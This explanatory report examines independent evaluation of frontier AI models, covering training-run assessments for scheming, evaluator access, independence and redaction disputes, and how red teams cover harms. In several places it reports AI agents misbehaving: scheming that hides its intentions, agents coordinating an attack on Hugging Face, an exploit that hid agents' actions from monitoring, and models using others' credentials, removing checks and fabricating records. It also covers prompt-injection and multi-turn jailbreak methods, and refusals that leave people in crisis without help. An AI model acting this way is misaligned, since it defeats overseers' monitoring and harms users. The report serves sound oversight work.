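All of this concerns a finished or nearly finished model. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* argued that outsiders should also examine the training that produced it. The worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo thinks a schemer escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might lack one of these protections, so scheming could be visible for a while in the middle of training and then continue undetected.

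Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. The simplest is testing intermediate checkpoints, which developers could start at once by running tests that an evaluator sends them. In a data inspection, the evaluator also looks at the training examples, exercises and rewards. This can show whether training rewarded the model for scheming, which no test of a checkpoint can establish. A process review covers the developer's decisions during training. If a developer sees alarming reasoning, trains on nicer-looking examples, and repeats this each time the problem returns, it may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning. Apollo wants the whole record because each of these decisions could look sensible on its own.

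The argument depends on scheming being much easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain", and accepts that scheming might not be visible at any stage. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal, since it intends to do these assessments itself. Still, part of the proposal is already normal practice. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists an April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 that compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier ones.

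OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of Apollo's July proposal, but the attack doesn't show that every test of a final checkpoint would have missed it. The breach happened during safety testing, as Axios points out, so a test did bring out the behaviour. The agents also coordinated on a shared message board, which is much less hidden than the scheming Apollo describes. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed the coordination, but testing an earlier checkpoint in the same way wouldn't have fixed that, because the fault would be in the harness.

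Training records might still have given an earlier warning. Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR staff, and Redwood's account (2026) mentions earlier incidents from training but puts them outside the investigation's scope. A training-run assessment could examine whether those incidents pointed towards the July attack. Until somebody does that, the case supports looking at training but doesn't prove that final tests were bound to fail.

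### What developers stand to lose

Apollo divides a developer's secrets into two kinds. Some are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of reasoning traces that a rival could use to train a copy of the model. A developer can protect these by keeping the evaluation on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. Others can be described in a sentence or two, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. Network controls can't stop an evaluator who has learned one of these from sharing it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

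This is the strongest part of the developers' case, because the same evaluators often work for several rivals and may unintentionally pass on what they know. Apollo replies that financial auditors and chip factories handle competing clients' secrets all the time. That is true, but an auditor can lose a licence over a leak, whereas an AI evaluator mostly risks its contract and reputation. As a precaution in the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI had the researchers escorted and gave them its own devices to use, which never left the premises.

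Such precautions take staff time, often just before a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better. That is a fair reason not to rely on outsiders alone, but it is also a reason to give them more information.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a way to negotiate over these risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, sets six types of access against seven security risks. The types range from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The risks are:

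- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- bypassing of safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, as when someone stole METR's access key
- access persistence

The framework gives each combination of access type and risk an indicative severity rating. If Birch asks for the model's internals, Alder can look up which risks are most serious for that type of access and choose technical, procedural or contractual controls to match. Alder might then give Birch an account that expires when the test ends instead of refusing the request. The framework also assigns responsibility for each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

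The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts rather than a count of incidents. Google supported the project. The matrix also covers only the security risks of giving access, so a developer that used it alone would learn nothing about the flaws that Birch might miss without that access.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep some material private. If Alder sees Birch's test prompts, it could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and a good score would then prove very little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer's model and the evaluator's private material, such as unpublished test sets.

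One way to keep both the test questions and the model weights private is to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. Encrypted prompts and encrypted model weights then went into an enclave at Google, where neither side could see the other's data. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

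AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned from the test that the method works but not how safe Gemini is. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. The method also seems better suited to a fixed set of prompts than to a red team that often changes its approach.

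### Questions to ask about access

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting evaluations that lists six kinds of context a report should give, including the evaluator's access to resources. When a report describes that access, these questions help readers judge how strong a conclusion the result can support.

| Question | If the answer is no, what the result can still support |
|---|---|
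| Did the evaluator test the version that people use? | A claim about an earlier version, plus the developer's word about what changed |
| Could it switch off the filters and use a helpful-only version? | A claim about how the whole product responded, but not about what the model can do or which safeguard stopped it |
| Did it see the raw reasoning? | A claim about what the model did, but not about whether it mentioned being tested |
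| Could it fine-tune the model or examine its internals? | A claim that the prompts it tried found nothing, with no firm upper limit on hidden abilities |
| Did it see earlier checkpoints and training records? | A claim about the model at the end of training, but not about what training rewarded |
| Did it have at least 20 business days? | A claim that a fairly quick search found no more than it reported |
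| Did it keep its test prompts secret from the developer? | A claim about prompts that the developer may have prepared for |

GPT-5.5 shows how much the first question can matter. After AISI found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's work is therefore evidence that an earlier set of safeguards failed, but the claim that the released safeguards block the known serious jailbreaks rests on OpenAI's account.

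## Independence and the right to publish

Suppose Alder gives Birch all the access it asks for, and Birch finds a jailbreak that still works on the released model. Birch's contract lets Alder remove confidential information from the report. Alder removes the pages about the jailbreak because they might help attackers, and Birch is not allowed to say that anything is missing. Readers get a detailed report by an outside evaluator that omits Birch's most important finding.

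It is hard to decide in general whether Birch is independent. Narrower questions are easier, because a contract or a published statement can answer them:

- Who chose the evaluator?
- Who pays it, in money or in kind?
- Who decides what it tests, and how?
- Does it own shares in the developer, or hope for other work from it?
- Who can stop or edit what it publishes?
- Who can end its access?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1, which METR (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can do well on some of these and badly on others. Transparency matters here because readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it.

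### A tie that came out late

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding, which became widely known only in January 2025, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong.

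Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it could access. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could read most of the answers. This doesn't show that it trained on the problems, but anyone who read the December announcement would have assumed that o3's score came from a benchmark independent of OpenAI. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, readers could have immediately asked for the score on the problems Epoch had held back from OpenAI.

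### Choosing, paying and ending

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* that Anthropic has compared its newest arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

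METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it avoids the most obvious financial tie. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. However, developers do give METR access and tokens, and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore hurt METR, though less than it would hurt a company that needs the next contract to pay its staff.

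Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to pay for all the evaluations needed. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client. But the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies under evaluation, so somebody else would have to choose who gets the money.

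A developer's quietest way to influence an evaluator is to not invite it to test the next model. This doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. For closed models, there is at least one encouraging case. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. Anthropic did not end METR's access, and by October had expanded it. But METR was criticising an argument, and nobody knows how a developer would react to a finding that delayed a release.

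### Who edits the report

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when it had not worked with the evaluator before. Its talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

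Both companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. But those secrets can also be evidence for an evaluator's findings. For example, if Alder's new training method makes its model's reasoning harder to read, Birch can't explain why monitoring has become less reliable without revealing something about the method.

Changes of emphasis are harder for readers to notice than redactions that the evaluator can mark. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said that their main conclusions stayed the same, which may well be true, but readers can't check this from the finished text. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access, and protection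 for evaluators from retaliation by the companies.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, that assessments come out promptly, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. The 2026 arrangements vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

### The pilot at OpenAI

The public learned the least from the three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Besides the exploit that could hide agents' actions, the researchers found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended.

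OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards but, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

In UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, the evaluators say the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency. The pilot was probably useful to OpenAI, which learned about several vulnerabilities. It gives everyone else evidence that the monitoring had serious flaws in July, but hardly any evidence about how well the monitoring works now.

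### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own scheme on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like that of an employee. METR, with a team of six, is the only evaluator in the third tier.

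The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more independence afterwards. For now, a favourable report from SecureBio is weaker evidence than a favourable one from METR, even if SecureBio's work is equally careful, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

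A separate METR project shows how much redaction can matter even when the evaluator controls its conclusions. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been removed, and said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

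The problem of redaction is worst for METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the review. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so an outside expert who disagrees with the forecast can't tell which step of the analysis to dispute.

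Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety argument, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research, so it would help if a third party could judge such redactions.

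METR's staff were still free to draw conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

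Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

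Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that one of the monitors failed for a week in August, for example, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if an engineer misremembers. But some facts aren't in any log, such as why a manager decided that a warning could wait, and OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish those.

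METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks.) METR sets the priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. They have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of the monitoring system, but they haven't yet agreed on its scope.

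Transluce has six weeks to study the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but readers should know about ties such as a possible buyout.

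The table compares the four arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each organisation | METR staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | In place by 15 October | Four months |
| Scope | Internal monitoring of agents | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
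| Access | Code and documents, on OpenAI's devices | Data on training, computing and unreleased models | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff interviews | Some technical staff | Yes | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI |
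| Pay | METR takes none | METR takes none | METR takes none | OpenAI supplies tools and computing for the tests |
| Redactions | Sensitive information; evaluators cannot disclose redactions independently | Any non-public information; METR can disclose that redactions happened | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Right to publish | Broad summary only | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Yes, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, with limits on what staff told Apollo |

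### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

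OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description seems fair, if incomplete, because most evaluators have never seen unreleased checkpoints or training data. The lack of standards is a weaker defence. It could explain why OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's, but Altman had already said what kind of access evaluators would get, and an employee doesn't need to involve management before a substantive conversation with a colleague. METR had also published its proposals, which included private interviews, a month earlier. If the follow-up work in 2027 comes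 with broader access, as OpenAI intends for Transluce, it will be easier to believe that the pilots were a first step.

### Three dismissals

Interviews are useful only if employees are not afraid to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

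OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

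The researchers reject this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

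No public evidence shows which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with evaluators, and they have not learned exactly what was forbidden. Some will presumably tell Apollo and METR less as a result. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR in November, so it has not pulled back entirely.

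### Six people in a large company

Even with generous terms, an evaluation team may be too small for the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. In the same article, however, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

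Krell is right about how much six people can cover, but small teams can still find important failures. In the OpenAI pilot, two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. The size of METR's team will hardly matter if it reports a serious problem at Anthropic, but if it reports finding none, readers will need to know which parts of the company it examined and which it didn't.

Adding evaluators may be difficult because the companies want to limit who can do the work. One measure discussed in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need two separate teams under that rule.

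## Covering the ways a model can fail

Birch's first job for Alder concerned a single harm, break-ins. Suppose Alder now wants to claim that its safeguards enforce its whole usage policy, in every language and on every product it sells. Birch can't try everything a customer might type, so it has to choose what to test. Coverage is evaluators' term for how much of the range of harms, attack types, languages and products the tests reach.

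Testers who choose what to test cover a model's possible failures unevenly. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper on organising human red teams, that testers tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Paying for more attempts may not help, because the extra testers could focus on the same weaknesses.

### A grid of 360 cells

One remedy is to list the values of each dimension before testing starts and treat every combination as a cell to fill. Birch's grid might use these values:

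| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Harm (6) | Break-ins, fraud, biological weapons, self-harm, hate speech, leaks of private data |
| Type of attack (5) | Plain request, false pretext, gradual escalation, instructions hidden in a document, disguised text |
| Language (4) | English, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili |
| Product surface (3) | Chat app, direct programming access, coding agent |

This gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 cells. One of them is fraud, under a false pretext, in Spanish, in the chat app. If Birch can make 900 attempts, it averages 2.5 per cell. When a failure appears in 10% of attempts in a cell, two attempts miss it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, Birch would need 29 attempts in that cell, or 10,440 for the whole grid.

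A failure is easier to find if it isn't confined to one cell. Each pairing of a harm with an attack type covers 12 cells (four languages on three product surfaces), so it gets 30 attempts. If a false pretext gets the model to help with fraud 10% of the time, whatever the language and surface, 30 attempts have only about a 4% chance of missing it. So 900 attempts are enough to find failures that depend on the harm and the attack type, but not failures that also need a particular language and surface.

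Weidinger and colleagues similarly note that the number of conversations needed for a reliable result in every combination grows with the product of the number of values in each dimension. Adding a dimension requires few extra conversations, however, if it doesn't interact with the others. In their data, race and gender did interact. Their separate effects did not fully explain how likely the model was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group.

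Birch could spread its attempts unevenly, making 29 in each of the 20 cells where a failure would do the most damage. That uses 580 attempts and leaves 320 for the other 340 cells, so at least 20 cells get none. This is a reasonable choice if Birch lists the empty cells. Some other cells are impossible, such as hidden instructions in a document when the chat app doesn't accept documents. Birch should cross those out before it has any results, because somebody may later be tempted to declare an awkward cell impossible.

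Evaluators can easily define surfaces too coarsely, because the same product can behave very differently under different settings. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked Grok 4.1 Fast in multi-turn conversations and succeeded 88.30% of the time. With the model's reasoning mode switched on, the success rate was 43.47%. If Alder's chat app has such a switch, Birch needs to treat the app as two surfaces, which adds 120 cells.

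A grid also contains only the harms its designers thought of. In The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, says that much of the safety work on extremism had looked at whether a model would help to plan an attack, make propaganda or develop weapons. Her team built a benchmark called Elevate to study an earlier stage, when somebody brings a grievance to a chatbot and the motivation to do harm is still developing. They tested 11 chatbots on it. Birch's grid has no row for this stage, and a team that works from a list of forbidden requests might never add one, because the person hasn't yet asked for anything forbidden.

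### What single prompts and refusal rates leave out

Even a full grid can mislead if every attempt is a single message and the grader only checks whether the model refused. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises both practices. It treats a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be.

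Single-prompt tests can miss failures because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from Anthropic in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, but slowly assembles a romance scam. Each question could pass as harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to target vulnerable people.

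Anthropic has a second model play the user. This second model responds to what the tested model has just written, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

Independent work suggests that the gap is large, at least for agents. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, built an automated attacker called STING, which breaks a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps and adapts them as the conversation goes on. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* reports that they ran it on 176 harmful tasks with agents built on several leading models. For some models, the agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as in existing single-prompt tests. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) similarly found that none of the models it tested, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and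 Google, resisted all the multi-turn attacks. Even against the most resistant model, 7.89% of the attacks succeeded.

Part of such a gap can come from the scoring. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a single prompt would fail 2% of the time and a conversation of 15 replies would fail 26% of the time, even without any persuasion. Birch should therefore record how long its conversations were. STING addresses this problem by measuring how quickly an attack succeeds as well as whether it does.

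Refusal rates are flawed in a different way, because they would give a perfect score to a model that refuses every question about suicide, even though it would fail a person who needs support and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that with a user in crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance.

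For Birch, this means pairing forbidden requests with similar but harmless ones, such as a question about how a small firm can protect its network. Without the harmless requests, Alder could pass in every cell by shipping a model that refuses everything. But pairing leaves fewer attempts for harmful requests. If half of the 900 attempts go to harmless requests, each cell gets an average of only 1.25 harmful ones.

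### Experts and people with first-hand knowledge

Who the testers are matters as much as what they test. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told a workshop summarised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that diverse teams make diverse testing possible. Her team borrows people from across Microsoft and brings in outside specialists on particular harms.

Specialists are most valuable when nobody else could recognise a dangerous answer. In an early example, Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months learning to talk to, jailbreak and assess a model. Amateurs could have produced far more text about pathogens, but could not have picked out the one correct step in a page of mistakes. But at ten minutes an attempt, 150 hours is 900 attempts, which would use up Birch's whole budget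 on one of its six harms.

People can also be experts on a harm because they are its usual targets. *STAR* tested this idea and is still one of the few careful studies of who should do the testing. For each conversation, a program generated up to five instructions from a template: which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, what topic to commit to and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, averaging about 16 turns each. Members of the targeted group conducted half of the hate speech and stereotype attacks, and outsiders conducted the other half. Two annotators then judged each conversation, and a third also judged it if they strongly disagreed.

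Members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at getting the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about that group, but they did judge the results differently. Annotators from the targeted group found that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives the figure for outsiders as 30% in its text and 39% in a table, and neither fits the same table's breakdown, which has 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and only the difference on hate speech (50% against 41%) was statistically significant. Still, the disagreements make sense, because members of a group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more willing to accept a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer.

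If Birch can afford only a few matched people, these results suggest using them as graders. But Birch may not find enough of them. Weidinger and colleagues missed their recruitment targets for three of the groups they wanted to cover, so those parts of the grid got less coverage than planned.

*STAR* used only English, and an English-speaking team can't test whether a model repeats a stereotype that exists mainly in Indonesian. For this reason, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised a challenge in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in chatbots, both in English and in their own languages.

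The case for testing many languages is weaker for other harms. In the EPFL team's tests of agents, harmful tasks succeeded at similar rates in all seven languages. The team had expected higher rates in languages with little training data, because earlier research had found that translating a request into such a language could get it past a model's safeguards. Birch might therefore spread its hate speech attempts over all four languages and make most of its break-in attempts in English, with a few in the others to check that the rates are also similar for Alder's model.

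### Two thousand competitors

A public competition can produce more attempts in a month than Birch could make in years. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces with fake tools and data. They made about 1.8 million attempts without knowing which model they were attacking, and more than 62,000 of those attempts got an agent to break its rules.

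Roughly 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's average success rate of 12.7% is a share of sessions, each of which could include many attempts. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Participants eventually made every model fail on every behaviour it was tested for.

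Competitors look for attacks that work almost anywhere, which a specialist in one harm has little reason to do. One attack in the competition was a template into which an attacker could insert nearly any harmful task. With only the task changed, it worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones. Those models are old now, but the finding suggests that Birch could save effort by trying known attacks before inventing any. Even if Alder's model resists them all, it may still be vulnerable to new ones.

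The crowd could choose only the type of attack. The organisers wrote the 44 scenarios and decided what counted as a violation, so nobody could win a prize for a harm they had overlooked. Part of the prize money depended on the total number of successes, which gave competitors a good reason to repeat a trick that worked. Singh and colleagues object more broadly that public events let the public judge finished systems but not influence those still in development, though they think such events help teach people how AI systems fail.

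### Automated attackers

Attacks generated by other models are the cheapest. If developers reward an attacking model only for success, it tends to repeat one trick. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed this by separating the choice of goal from the attack. Its method first generates many goals, each with its own criteria for success, then uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker to pursue whichever goal it receives, rewarding variety as well as success. In one harmless example, the goal is to write a text that makes an AI reading it recommend daily exercise.

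*DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewarding an attack generator for attacks that differ in meaning from past ones can encourage variety at first but lose its effect as training continues. An evaluator who uses such a system should therefore check how varied its final attacks are, rather than assume that the training made them varied.

The newer auditor agents described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* can change the task and the environment as well as write prompts, and they plan their next attempt based on what the tested model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Nobody had to ask for anything harmful in these cases, so Birch's grid would have missed them, because all its attack types assume a hostile user or document. OpenAI turns such findings into repeatable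 tests, as it did with GPT-4 and Base64.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of automatically finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers (filters that are themselves models) between 20 April and 11 September. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system took at most 48 hours to identify the vulnerabilities it found.

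If that is right, two days of computing did better than nearly five months of human effort. But Anthropic both ran and judged the comparison, which covered one harm and one kind of safeguard. Winning 23 of 24 tests also doesn't mean the system found everything the people did. The bounty hunters might have found a few jailbreaks that the system would never have tried, which would be a reason to keep paying them.

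### Three ways to measure variety

Because testers can make so many attempts, the number of attempts is a poor guide to coverage. Counting filled cells can also mislead. Birch could fill its grid with 360 attempts, one in each cell, and report 100% coverage while missing nine out of ten of the failures that appear 10% of the time. The number of filled cells is informative only alongside the number of attempts in each and a description of how hard the testers tried. An average over many cells has a similar weakness, and Cisco warns that a model's overall success rate can hide large differences between attack strategies.

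Another measure is the distance between prompts. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the lists are. Prompts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. This catches simple repetition, such as a thousand rewordings of one request. The researchers behind the Gray Swan competition used it to look for reused attacks. They linked successful attacks on different behaviours if their similarity was above 0.9, and found groups of almost identical texts that worked on at least five behaviours and two models.

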